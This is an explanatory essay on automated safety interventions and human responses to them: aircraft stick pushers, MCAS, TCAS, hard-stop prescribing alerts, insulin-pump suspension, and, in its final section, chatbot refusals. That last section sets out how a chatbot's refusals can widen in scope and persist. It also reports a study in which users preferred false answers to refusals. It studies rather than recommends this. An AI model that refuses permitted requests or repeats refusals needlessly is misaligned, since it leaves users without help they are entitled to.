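Many airliners warn of a stall with a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column. Some also have a stick pusher, which automatically moves the column forward. *Loss of Control on Approach* (NTSB, 2010), a US accident report, describes the pusher on the Bombardier Q400, a propeller airliner. It moves the elevator, the hinged tail surface that raises or lowers the nose, to 2 degrees nose-down and pushes both pilots' columns forward. It normally keeps pushing until the angle of attack falls below the level that triggers the shaker. The Q400's pusher acts once the wing has stalled, while those on some other regional aircraft act just before.

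Pilots can switch the pusher off with a button or overpower it by pulling with 80 pounds of force (about 36 kilograms) at first and 66 pounds after that. An engineering manager from Bombardier testified that the push was meant to be strong enough to make a pilot ease off, but not too strong to override if the pusher went off by mistake. Designers of coupled emergency steering have to make the same compromise.

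### Colgan Air Flight 3407

On the night of 12 February 2009, a Q400 operated by Colgan Air was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot. Neither pilot reacted as the speed fell. At 131 knots (243 km/h) the stick shaker started and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The aircraft was not close to stalling. The crew had set a switch for icing conditions, which triggered the warning at a speed 15 knots higher than usual, so they were still 20 to 22 knots above the stall.

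Within a second of the warning, the captain pulled the column back with a force of 37 pounds. The angle of attack rose from about 8 to 13 degrees and the wing stalled. The warning had come in plenty of time, but the captain's reaction to it caused the stall.

The stick pusher then activated three times. The captain pulled back with 41 pounds of force after the first activation, 90 after the second and 160 after the third. Overpowering the pusher took 80 pounds, which the second and third pulls exceeded. The aircraft crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

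The captain's first pull may have been a reflex. The NTSB could not rule out that he was startled and grabbed the column roughly. A startle reflex can hardly explain the later pulls, because the pusher activated for the second time about 13 seconds after the shaker started. But the captain also showed no sign of overriding the pusher deliberately. He made none of the standard stall callouts and did not silence the autopilot-disconnect horn. The investigators concluded that he was startled and confused, and did not recognise the push as a proper step in recovering from a stall.

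If the captain had let the pusher lower the nose and then flown the recovery properly, the aircraft might have regained speed in time. The investigators say only that it might have, partly because the first officer had raised the flaps without being asked, which increased the aircraft's stall speed. Even if the pusher had been impossible to overpower, the captain would still have had to fly the recovery.

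### How many pilots pull

An earlier crew had responded as the captain did. In October 2004, a Pinnacle Airlines jet flying without passengers stalled at 41,000 feet, and its crew pulled back with increasing force after three activations of the pusher. Accident reports can't show how common this is, because a crew that lets the pusher work and lands safely rarely appears in one.

After the Buffalo crash, another Colgan crew also lost track of the icing switch and was surprised by the stick shaker on a night approach to Burlington, Vermont. The captain pushed forward, applied full power and landed normally. She was already flying by hand, so she did not also have to take over from an autopilot when the warning came.

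Two instructors who demonstrate the pusher in simulators think that most pilots resist it. A Colgan check airman, a pilot who trains and tests others, told the investigators that about 75% of pilots tried to override it. Paul Kolisch, a training supervisor at Mesaba Airlines, said in a Flight Safety Foundation article that "virtually every pilot we train on a stick pusher will pull against the pusher." Both were giving impressions rather than counts, but their accounts suggest that the Colgan captain's resistance was less unusual than its outcome.

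*An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* gives counts for a closely related situation, in which pilots had a stick shaker but no pusher. Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues put 45 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator. The pilots thought they were flying a familiarisation approach to Washington's Reagan National Airport. At 2,100 feet, a tailwind built up to 74 knots within five seconds and stalled the aircraft. All 45 agreed or strongly agreed that the event had surprised them.

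All the pilots recovered, but only 19 completed the most important step, holding the nose-down input until the stick shaker stopped. Ten followed the whole procedure. One pilot who followed it lost 610 feet and banked less than 15 degrees. Another raised the nose, pushed only intermittently and corrected for the aircraft's rolling so strongly that it got worse. That pilot reached 73 degrees of bank and lost 1,700 feet, after starting less than 2,000 feet above the ground.

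Some of the other 26 may have pushed and let go too soon rather than pulled, and there was no automatic push for them to resist. The researchers had briefed every pilot on the correct procedure beforehand, but like the information sheet in Paula and colleagues' braking experiment, the briefing was not enough for most people once the event took them by surprise.

### Practice that helps and practice that harms

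Some pilots regularly practise the wrong response. Crews may have to test the pusher before the first flight of the day, and pilots tend to hold the column against it during the test. Lou Németh, a training captain quoted in Rosenkrans's *Worth the Wait* (2013), calls this "absolutely the opposite of what you should do" if the pusher activates in flight. The NTSB warned that the habit could carry over to a real activation. The Colgan captain had done these tests on his previous aircraft, but nobody can tell whether they affected him.

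Simulator practice probably helps. Kolisch, who was at Pinnacle by 2013, told Rosenkrans that pilots pull at first even after an instructor has repeatedly told them not to, but release the column once they've practised a few times. He gave no figures. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, many pilots were not proficient on their first training run, but after training the average pilot recovered well. By then they knew a stall was coming, so the result shows they had learned the movement but doesn't show whether they would make it when surprised.

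Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023) did test how pilots handled a surprise after training, in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* Forty airline pilots practised stall recovery in a simulator that also had no pusher. Half slowed the aircraft into each stall themselves, passing successive warnings before they recovered. The other half started each exercise with the warning already active and had to respond at once. Some instructors had worried that flying past warnings would teach pilots to ignore them.

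In the surprise test, both groups of pilots began to push the nose down about two and a half seconds after a gust set off the stall. In level flight a pilot feels 1 g, and pushing the nose down reduces it. Pilots who had flown into the stalls themselves during training pushed less hard, going down to an average of 0.50 g, compared with 0.39 g for the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the change since a test before the training differed significantly between the groups.

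A hard push can save height, but it can also start an overcorrection. One pilot pushed down to 0.11 g, close to weightlessness, then pulled up too early and set off the stick shaker again. A captain at the cargo airline UPS said that in training, pilots who had lowered the nose were strongly tempted to level off long before the aircraft had enough speed, and so they stalled it a second time. A pilot can therefore accept the first few seconds of a justified intervention and still undo it by ending the recovery too soon.

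### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX pilots who resisted an automatic nose-down command were right to do so. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, from the US aviation regulator, explains what went wrong. The aircraft's engines are larger than its predecessor's and mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack is high.

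The original MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS lowered the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. According to the FAA (2020), this happened on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed near Jakarta in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing all 157. A workshop had miscalibrated the Lion Air aircraft's sensor during an earlier repair.

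Pilots could reverse MCAS's stabilizer movement with the electric trim switches. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. MCAS also moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount each time, regardless of the stabilizer's current position.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each command moved the stabilizer 2 degrees and the pilot trimmed back 1.5 degrees before letting go. The stabilizer would be half a degree out of position after one round and 3 degrees out after six. The pilot would have to pull harder and harder on the column to keep the nose up, until the elevator, which the column controls, could no longer make up for the stabilizer. A pilot who made the full correction every time could keep the aircraft level, but would have to repeat it every few seconds while dealing with several other alerts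 caused by the same faulty sensor.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure for a stabilizer that moves when it shouldn't. The order left the design unchanged and relied on pilots to recognise and stop the fault. The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened four months later. The FAA then required that safe flight after a stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

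### What the redesign changed

Boeing changed three properties of MCAS that bear directly on the pilot's ability to resist it.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor comparison | Used one angle-of-attack sensor | Uses two, and rejects a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Number of activations | Could act again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch | Acts once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and again only after it has been low |
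| Maximum authority | Moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount each time, whatever its position | Stops at a limit that leaves the pilot enough control with the column alone |

The sensor comparison makes false activations rarer, and the limits on repeats and total movement keep any that still occur controllable. Both are needed because the two sensors could be wrong in the same way, for instance if ice affected both. The comparison would then miss the error and MCAS would push the nose down, but only once and by a limited amount.

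Limiting MCAS seems to have reduced safety only slightly, if at all. Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft's basic stall behaviour with and without the system and found that it met the rules in both cases. MCAS mainly makes the column feel right, so it doesn't need enough power to overwhelm the pilot. Emergency steering, by contrast, has to move the car a certain distance even if the driver resists.

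Boeing also added a monitor that compares the aircraft's two flight control computers and shuts down erroneous stabilizer commands. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree now works on every aircraft, instead of only those with an optional display. Pilots received eight new or revised procedures and additional training.

### Whether pilots tested the new version

Boeing and the FAA tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator, using two-person crews made up of Boeing pilots and pilots from airlines that operate the 737 MAX. They chose airline pilots with a range of experience from US and foreign carriers. The tests covered the changes to MCAS, other cockpit changes and the revised checklists. The FAA accepted Boeing's analysis that two pilots could manage the workload.

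In September 2020, aviation authorities and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union completed another evaluation at London Gatwick. They judged the design changes suitable for operation and the proposed training acceptable. Engineers also measured how much force pilots could apply to a mock-up of the manual trim wheels, because of concerns that the wheels had been too hard to turn during the accidents.

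These were pass-or-fail approval tests, so a verdict of "acceptable" doesn't give a rate of correct responses to compare with Schroeder and colleagues' 19 out of 45. Crews evaluating a redesigned system presumably expected it to misbehave, unlike the crews in the two accidents. That matters less than it would have for the old design because, if the new limits work as intended, a pilot who is slow to understand a false activation can still fly the aircraft with the column.

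### Commands that the pilot has to carry out

Some aircraft safety systems issue commands but leave the flying to the pilot. Because these systems apply no force that pilots could fight, pilots resist by ignoring the command or doing the opposite. They can also respond too strongly, because they decide how hard to carry out the command.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and, if a collision threatens, commands the pilot to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate so that one crew is commanded to climb and the other to descend.

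In a hypothetical example, two aircraft are at the same altitude. One is told to climb and the other to descend, each at 1,500 feet per minute, and they will pass in 20 seconds. If both pilots comply, each aircraft moves 500 feet and they pass 1,000 feet apart. If one pilot does nothing, they pass 500 feet apart. If one pilot goes the wrong way at the same rate, both aircraft move in the same direction and the vertical gap stays at zero. An opposite response is therefore much worse than none, because it cancels the separation created by the other crew.

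In July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, an air traffic controller told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to descend. Shortly afterwards, their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, commanded a climb. The crew followed the controller's instruction over the conflicting TCAS command and kept descending. The crew of a Boeing cargo aircraft also descended, as their own TCAS had commanded, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

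Pilots can also comply too strongly and create a conflict with a third aircraft. If one pilot in the example climbed at 3,000 feet per minute, the aircraft would rise 1,000 feet instead of 500. It would be further from the other aircraft, but flight paths are commonly 1,000 feet apart vertically, so it might now be level with a third. Someone who counted only whether pilots moved in the commanded direction would record this climb as a correct response.

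On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the TCAS command itself. This removes the pilot's delay and should prevent both opposite and excessive manoeuvres as long as the autopilot stays engaged. The pilot only has to avoid interfering, but can still disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. Pilots may resist an automatic intervention, as the Colgan captain did when he pulled against the stick pusher.

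Obeying an automated command can be a mistake if another system's command is more urgent. A stalled aircraft close to the ground may set off a terrain warning that calls "PULL UP" while the pilot needs to lower the nose. Rosenkrans reports that Kolisch showed a conference a video of an airline crew facing this conflict in a simulator and commented, "Pulling up kills you." The Q400's designers had dealt with this by suppressing the "pull up" call while the stick shaker is active, so that a startled pilot would not have to choose between the two systems.

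### When less authority helps

Reducing the system's authority worked for MCAS because the pilots were right to resist it but could not overcome it. It would not have helped on Colgan Air Flight 3407. Even the captain's first pull of 41 pounds might have overridden a weaker stick pusher. A pusher able to hold against his last pull would have needed about twice the force, and a pilot would have had to overcome that same force to counter a false push close to the ground. If the system had ignored the column altogether, as decoupled steering ignores the wheel, the pilot would have had no quick way to counter a faulty sensor.

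As with emergency steering, the right force for a stick pusher depends on how often the system is wrong. Comparing sensors, which made MCAS safer, could therefore justify a stronger push. Pilots would still need to practice letting the nose go down, because they have to complete the recovery once the pusher stops.

TCAS exerts no force on the controls, so force plays no part when pilots comply too strongly with its commands. A clearer target rate of climb, or an autopilot that flies exactly that rate, addresses the excess directly. Making the command less urgent could reduce some excessive responses, but more pilots would probably respond late or not at all.

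## Medicine: alerts that cannot be dismissed and insulin pumps that suspend delivery

A doctor ordering a drug has more time than a pilot in a stall, so hospital software can block the order until the doctor phones a pharmacist. Researchers in Philadelphia tested such a block in a randomised trial, but an ethics board stopped it early because some patients had gone without drugs they needed. Some insulin pumps suspend delivery when blood sugar is falling. If the user also eats sugar in response, the combined effect may raise blood sugar too much.

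### A nearly hard stop on two drugs

Warfarin prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (TMP/Sulfa) makes that bleeding much more likely. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who prescribed both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing the two together. Ordinary on-screen alerts did not look promising either. Earlier studies had modest results, which *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) attributes to clinicians' low response to alerts.

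The hospital therefore made an alert much harder to override, as Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to the new alert or the usual phone call. If a clinician in the alert group ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, a window blocked the order with a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need for the TMP/Sulfa".

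Clinicians could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weakened immune systems. The second route required nobody else's agreement, so the alert was not quite a hard stop. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes.

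| | Nearly hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 (logged but not shown) |
| Clinicians involved | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Drug not reordered within 10 minutes | 57.2% | 13.5% |

The share of alerts followed by a reorder of the drug fell from 86.5% to 42.8%, or by about half. Strom and Schinnar write that the alert made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but 88% is the reduction in odds.

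That is still a large effect for an alert. But clinicians reordered the drug after 83 of the 194 alerts, even though the window labeled the combination prohibited. They gave pneumonia as the reason only seven times, so there is little sign that they learned to enter a false one. In the other cases they presumably phoned the pharmacy or ran into the block again. Patients averaged nearly four alerts each, so the alerts do not represent 194 separate decisions.

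The alert worked best in the first three months, and then the share of desired responses steadily declined. The two groups still differed at the end of the trial, but the effect might have been smaller in a longer trial.

### Why the ethics board stopped the trial

The university's ethics board at first questioned whether the researchers could ethically withhold the alert from the control group, because it was convinced the alert would work. It eventually approved the trial on condition that the researchers check for unintended consequences every month. It stopped the trial after about six of the planned seven months because treatment had been delayed or not given for four patients in the alert group. One had waited three days for TMP/Sulfa, and another, who was critically ill, had not received it as protection against infection. The other two had waited one day and three days for warfarin.

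The researchers found no infection or clot in the four patients' records that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine, the university's health system, says none of the four were harmed, though that may have been luck. If all four were among the 52 patients whose orders set off an alert, about 8% of those patients had their treatment delayed or omitted. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

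The wording of the alert may have contributed to the warfarin delays. Its instructions for starting warfarin were to stop the antibiotic first, and it mentioned the pharmacy only for clinicians whose patients urgently needed the antibiotic. A clinician whose patient was already taking the antibiotic and needed both drugs had no obvious way to prescribe both.

The trial's main measure could not detect such delays, because a clinician who gave up on an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed would have counted as responding as desired. The researchers found the delays only because they looked for them separately.

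Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the alert's benefits outweighed these harms, because nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many had bled. If the alert kept 20 patients off the combination and one in 20 would otherwise have had a serious bleed (both figures are invented), it would have prevented one serious bleed and caused four delays. Stopping the trial was a reasonable precaution, since pharmacists could go back to phoning everyone, but it doesn't prove that the block did more harm than good.

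### Which alerts justify a hard stop

Most research on prescribing alerts is more encouraging. The review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, mostly of alerts that interrupt the clinician. Almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that examined patient outcomes reported a benefit. The two exceptions the review mentions are the Philadelphia trial and a study of heart surgery in which wound infections rose after the hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics.

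Both alerts discouraged a treatment that some patients needed. An alert that recommends a lower dose or an extra blood test is probably less dangerous when it is wrong, because the patient still gets the drug.

Override rates are hard to compare between studies because researchers use "hard stop" for different things. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a hard stop requires a significant action, such as consulting a pharmacist, while a soft stop usually requires only an acknowledgement. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies the term to any alert that the prescriber must answer before continuing. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes an intermediate design at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, where physicians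 enter a password to override an alert. This takes more effort than a click, but the physician doesn't have to persuade anyone.

The share of overrides that are correct gives a better idea of how much needless work and delay a hard stop would cause. In the Seoul emergency department that Park and colleagues studied, reviewers judged 340 overrides correct and 15 wrong. If all those alerts had been hard stops, physicians would have had to call a pharmacist to justify about 23 correct orders for every wrong one. Even if the pharmacist caught every wrong order, that would be worthwhile only if a wrong order did, on average, at least 23 times as much harm as the call and the delay. A potentially fatal drug interaction could easily be that harmful, but a mild one would not be. A well-chosen alert would stop fewer correct orders for every wrong one.

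A hard stop also gives clinicians a reason to look for a way around it. *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers, 2022) notes that workarounds often appear beneficial at first but frequently endanger patients. In Philadelphia, clinicians could officially get around the block by phoning the pharmacist, who could at least question the order. If a hospital removed that option, clinicians with a good reason to prescribe both drugs might find a workaround that nobody checks.

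A learned model could estimate each patient's risk of bleeding instead of flagging everyone who takes both drugs, as these rule-based alerts do, and fewer false alerts would make a hard stop easier to justify. But a risk score is harder for a pharmacist to check than whether a patient takes both drugs, so clinicians might be less able to tell when an override is right.

### How a pump suspends insulin

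People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose). An insulin pump gives them a small continuous supply, called basal insulin, and larger doses at meals. Too much insulin can lower their glucose below 3.9 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), which people with diabetes call a low. A severe low can make a person lose consciousness.

Many pumps receive readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. One type suspends basal insulin for up to two hours if the sensor detects low glucose and the user ignores the alarm. Other pumps act before glucose is low. *Severe Hypoglycemia* explains that the MiniMed 640G normally suspends basal insulin when glucose is no more than 3.9 mmol/L above a lower limit set for the patient and the pump predicts that glucose will be within 1.1 mmol/L of that limit in 30 minutes.

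With a limit of 3.4 mmol/L, for example, the pump can suspend insulin when glucose is at or below 7.3 and predicted to be at or below 4.5 in 30 minutes. Suppose the sensor reads 6.0 and glucose is falling by 0.06 mmol/L a minute. At that rate, glucose will be 4.2 in 30 minutes, so the pump suspends insulin. Delivery resumes within two hours unless the user intervenes.

Automated insulin delivery (a hybrid closed loop) can also increase insulin when glucose is high, but users still have to program insulin for meals. It prevents many glucose lows. In a randomised trial of 72 people prone to lows, automated delivery reduced their risk by more than half compared with a sensor and an ordinary pump (Ghura, *Automated insulin delivery benefits type 1 diabetes individuals at high hypoglycemia risk*).

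However, the insulin already under the skin keeps working after the pump stops. *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, a British guideline, warns against relying on suspension alone to treat low glucose because it works too slowly. Someone whose glucose is already low still needs to eat sugar.

### Two corrections that add up

The usual advice for low blood glucose is to eat 15 grams of fast-acting sugar, check glucose after 15 minutes and repeat if it is still low. This rule dates from the 1980s, before continuous glucose sensors existed, according to Type1Better's *Treatment of Hypoglycemia*, an article from a Canadian research project. The rule does not account for a pump that has already stopped delivering insulin.

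Pinsker, Bartee and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia*, express the missing insulin as an amount of sugar:

sugar equivalent = basal rate × length of suspension × grams of carbohydrate covered by one unit of insulin

For a person who normally receives 1 unit of insulin an hour and needs 1 unit for every 12 grams of carbohydrate, a 70-minute suspension has the same effect as eating about 14 grams (1 unit an hour × 1.17 hours × 12 grams per unit). If the person also eats 15 grams, the total effect is the same as eating about 29 grams.

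Suppose this person's glucose is 3.5 mmol/L and would otherwise stay there, and each gram raises it by 0.2 (another invented figure). Fifteen grams would raise it to 6.5 without the suspension and 9.3 with it, both below 10, the usual upper limit of the target range. But many people eat more than that, and Type1Better cites a 2016 study in which 121 adults ate an average of 32 grams to treat a low. That amount would raise this person's glucose to 9.9 without the suspension and 12.7 with it.

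A person who eats carbohydrate after the pump suspends insulin hasn't overridden it, because both actions are meant to raise glucose. Eating 15 grams can be sensible if insulin is still flowing, and so can suspending insulin if the person eats nothing. Doing both is an overcorrection if together they raise glucose too high. A driver overcorrects similarly by steering hard in the same direction as an automatic swerve. The driver can at least feel the wheel turning, whereas a pump user who feels the low glucose can't feel that insulin has stopped.

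Eating sugar starts to raise glucose within minutes, while suspending insulin takes effect over the next few hours. A person who checks after 15 minutes may see only part of the combined effect and eat again.

### How often glucose rises too far

Pinsker and colleagues observed 10 adults with an experimental predictive pump for 20 hours in a clinic. Overnight, the researchers raised basal insulin in steps to make the pump suspend delivery. In 52 of the 59 suspensions they recorded, nobody had a low or needed sugar, and glucose rose modestly afterwards, by an average of 1.3 mmol/L in the suspensions where they could measure it.

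In the other seven, all after meals, staff gave 5 to 16 grams of sugar, with an average of 9.9. The insulin withheld during these suspensions was equivalent to another 14.2 grams. Nobody needed a second dose. Glucose rose by an average of 3.0 mmol/L and levelled off between 4.9 and 9.3 mmol/L, so it never went too high. The two people who received 16 grams had rises of 4.2 and 5.8 mmol/L.

These results suggest that less than 15 grams can be enough, but there were only seven cases, and the study's lead researcher chose each dose. Nobody received the 20 grams at the upper end of the guidelines, let alone the 32 grams from the Canadian study, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when pump users eat as much as they would without the pump.

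In everyday life, glucose often does rise too far after a low. *Long-Term Performance of Two Systems for Automated Insulin Delivery in Adults* (Fisker, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 60 days of sensor data from 139 Danish adults. On average, 45.1% of each person's lows were followed within two hours by a reading above 10 mmol/L, which researchers call rebound hyperglycaemia. Fisker and colleagues contrast this with a rate of about a third among people whose sensors were not linked to a pump, and suggest that eating carbohydrate during a suspension could explain the difference. *Evaluating Insulin Delivery Systems Using Dynamic Glucose Region Plots* also mentions more frequent rebounds with automated delivery and gives a similar explanation.

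The explanation is plausible, but sensor data don't show how much sugar people ate when their blood sugar was low. These people also were not randomly assigned to automated delivery, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Suspending insulin can also raise glucose too far even if the user does nothing. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* reviews trials of a system that suspended insulin overnight. Among adolescents and adults, the share of nights with a reading below 3.3 mmol/L was 21% with the system and 33% without it. But morning glucose was above 10 mmol/L more often with the system, after 27% of nights compared with 21% in participants over 14, and 42% compared with 32% in those aged 11 to 14. Some participants may have eaten during the night, but the missing insulin alone could explain the difference. Overeating may therefore have contributed little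 to some of the rebounds in the Danish data.

### Whether smaller doses of sugar work

Several groups of specialists already recommend less sugar to treat a low in people with automated insulin delivery. Boughton, Hartnell and colleagues (2020) say in *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* that 4 grams is sometimes enough for a mild one. For pregnant women, the Italian position statement *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* suggests 4 to 7 grams instead of 15. Another set of Italian guidelines, *Recommendations for recognizing, risk stratifying, treating, and managing children and adolescents*, recommends 0.1 grams per kilogram of body weight for children with these systems and 0.3 for others. A 30-kilogram child would take 3 grams instead of 9.

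The Canadian project Type1Better, however, concludes that in many cases 15 grams of sugar is not excessive, even with automated pumps. In a study it describes, people with these pumps took 16 grams for a low, and only 45% of the lows ended within 15 minutes. On average, a low took 21 minutes and more sugar to end.

Both sides could be right, because they look at different times. If the missing insulin acts mainly later, 15 grams may be too little to end a low in 15 minutes and still contribute to high glucose two hours later. The depth of the low also matters. *Non-severe hypoglycemia in type 1 diabetes* (Taleb, Gingras and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that used insulin to lower participants' glucose. According to Type1Better, when glucose was between 3.0 and 3.5 mmol/L, 16 grams ended 25% of lows within 15 minutes and 32 grams ended close to 50%. Advice to eat only 4 grams could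 be dangerous for someone whose glucose is already that low and still falling.

There still seems to be no randomised comparison of small and standard doses in people with automated delivery, which would be more conclusive than any of these studies. The REMODAL trial, listed in Veeva's *Updating preventive and treatment guidelines for hypoglycemia*, comes close. It compares smaller doses taken when glucose reaches 5.0 mmol/L with the traditional treatment below 4.0. Because it changes both the dose and the timing, a good result wouldn't show which helped. ANZCTR's *2025 Diabetes Camp Research Proposal*, from the Australian and New Zealand trial registry, describes a plan to find the best dose for children with different insulin delivery systems.

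### Informing the user or limiting the pump

Some clinics already tell users what the pump does. A British leaflet, ABCD's *Hybrid Closed Loop*, explains that users should treat lows differently because the system suspends insulin when it predicts one. Boughton and colleagues advise users to check how much insulin the system has delivered before deciding how much to eat.

Turning that information into a dose is difficult because the user has to consider how long the pump was suspended, how much insulin is still active, how fast glucose is changing and any recent exercise, all while feeling unwell. Pinsker and colleagues suggest that the device should recommend an amount, as an app for the OpenAPS system already does.

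Some users may not follow the recommendation. *Follow-Up Support for Effective type 1 Diabetes self-management (The FUSED Model)*, a review of interview studies, found that some people deliberately eat more than they were trained to because they don't trust the recommended amount. Others overeat because they are panicked, disoriented or hungry, or because a worried relative urges them to. Pinsker and colleagues add that sensor readings lag behind blood glucose, so a person who has already eaten enough may still see a low number. They expect clinicians will have to repeat the training.

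The closest evidence on whether information helps comes from *Mitigation of rebound hyperglycemia with real time continuous glucose monitoring data*, by Acciaroli, Welsh and Akturk. They compared rebounds in 75 people over four weeks without live sensor readings and four weeks with them, and linked live readings and predictive alerts to a reduction in rebounds. But the readings showed people where their glucose was heading, not how much insulin a pump had already withheld.

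When users eat sugar to treat a low, it may also help to enter it in the pump. According to the Italian position statement on pregnancy, DBLG1 and CamAPS FX let users do this. Control-IQ, SmartGuard and Smart Adjust don't, so they can respond to the resulting rise in blood sugar as they would to any other. Ghura reports that two people in the trial of 72 had severe lows, which are more dangerous than a temporary high, after sugar they had eaten triggered an automatic correction dose of insulin.

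Users can cause the same problem when their glucose is high. Boughton and colleagues warn that adding a manual dose after the system has already increased insulin is likely to cause low glucose. Checking how much insulin the system has delivered would help here too.

Limiting the pump, for example by shortening its suspensions, would reduce the insulin deficit afterwards but would probably allow more lows. Changing what the pump does after a low might be better. *Rebound hyperglycemia in children with type 1 diabetes using automated insulin delivery* (Ranjan, Tidemand and colleagues, 2025) compared 190 children and adolescents using Control-IQ or the MiniMed 780G. Rebounds were about equally frequent with both systems, but they lasted 30% longer and were 34% more severe with Control-IQ. This may be because the 780G can give correction doses every five minutes, while Control-IQ gives one at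 most every hour. But the children were not randomly assigned to the two systems, which also use different sensors.

None of these studies compares informing the user with limiting the pump, so they don't show which works better. The answer may depend on the time of day. A user who is awake can read that the pump has already withheld enough insulin to cover 14 grams of carbohydrate, and eat less. At night the user is usually asleep and can't read the message, and a shorter suspension would remove protection from someone who may not notice low blood sugar.

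## Chatbots that refuse or redirect

A chatbot's refusal appears on the screen, whereas a person with an insulin pump can't feel that it has stopped delivering. The user can take as long as they like to respond, and getting past the refusal may take little effort, since they can ask again, try another chatbot or search the web. Researchers have mostly measured how people feel about refusals, and seldom what they do next. Two of the main studies from 2026 had no human users.

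### Five kinds of intervention

When a user asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller is dangerous, it can hold back in several ways, and each can have more or less authority.

| Intervention | What the user gets | What more authority would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | No answer | Refusing all questions about medicines, or refusing again after the user explains |
| Partial answer | General information without the dose | Leaving out more, or leaving it out of later answers too |
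| Referral | Advice to contact a doctor, a crisis line or a friend | Referring at milder signs of trouble, or again after the user declines |
| Transfer | An answer from a different model | Transferring on more topics, or for more than one message |
| Ending the conversation | No further replies | Ending it for more reasons, or also blocking new conversations |

The authority of a chatbot's intervention depends mainly on its scope and its persistence (how long it lasts and how often it is repeated), and a single reply isn't enough to judge either. A chatbot can also combine interventions, such as by withholding a drug's dose and giving the number of a poison centre.

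### Refusals compared with wrong answers

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied refusals supposedly due to a lack of knowledge rather than a risk of harm. They showed 599 adults in the United States 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. For each question, each participant saw a correct answer, a false answer or a refusal, which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

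| Group | Refusals | Correct answers | False answers | Satisfaction with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 0 | 9 | 9 | n/a |
| Rare, unexplained | 2 | 8 | 8 | 1.23 |
| Rare, explained | 2 | 8 | 8 | 1.91 |
| Frequent, unexplained | 4 | 7 | 7 | 1.24 |
| Frequent, explained | 4 | 7 | 7 | 1.41 |

The chatbot explained in only half a sentence that it had not found enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. This explanation clearly raised satisfaction when refusals were rare, but the increase was much smaller and not statistically significant when they were frequent.

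Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can't make up for a system that repeatedly fails to answer. Repeated wording may also have made the explanations less effective. People who saw four explained refusals read each reason twice, instead of once as in the two-refusal group, and a stock phrase is probably less convincing the second time. A chatbot that gave a specific reason each time might do better. Explanations may still have some value when refusals are frequent. After the session, people who had read them viewed AI refusals in general less negatively, whether they had seen two refusals or four.

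In every group that saw refusals, people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Refusals in this experiment replaced false answers as often as correct ones, so about half of them kept participants from receiving a false answer, but participants had no way to tell which ones did.

Their dissatisfaction did not spread to the other replies. Average satisfaction over the whole session was 3.38 without refusals and 3.21 with two explained refusals. If the other 16 replies had still averaged 3.38, two refusals rated 1.91 would have lowered the session average to (16 × 3.38 + 2 × 1.91) / 18 ≈ 3.22, almost exactly the measured 3.21. The five groups also gave the system similar overall ratings, covering trust, usefulness and intention to use it again. A few refusals in 15 minutes therefore did not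 seem to put people off the chatbot, though months of refusals might.

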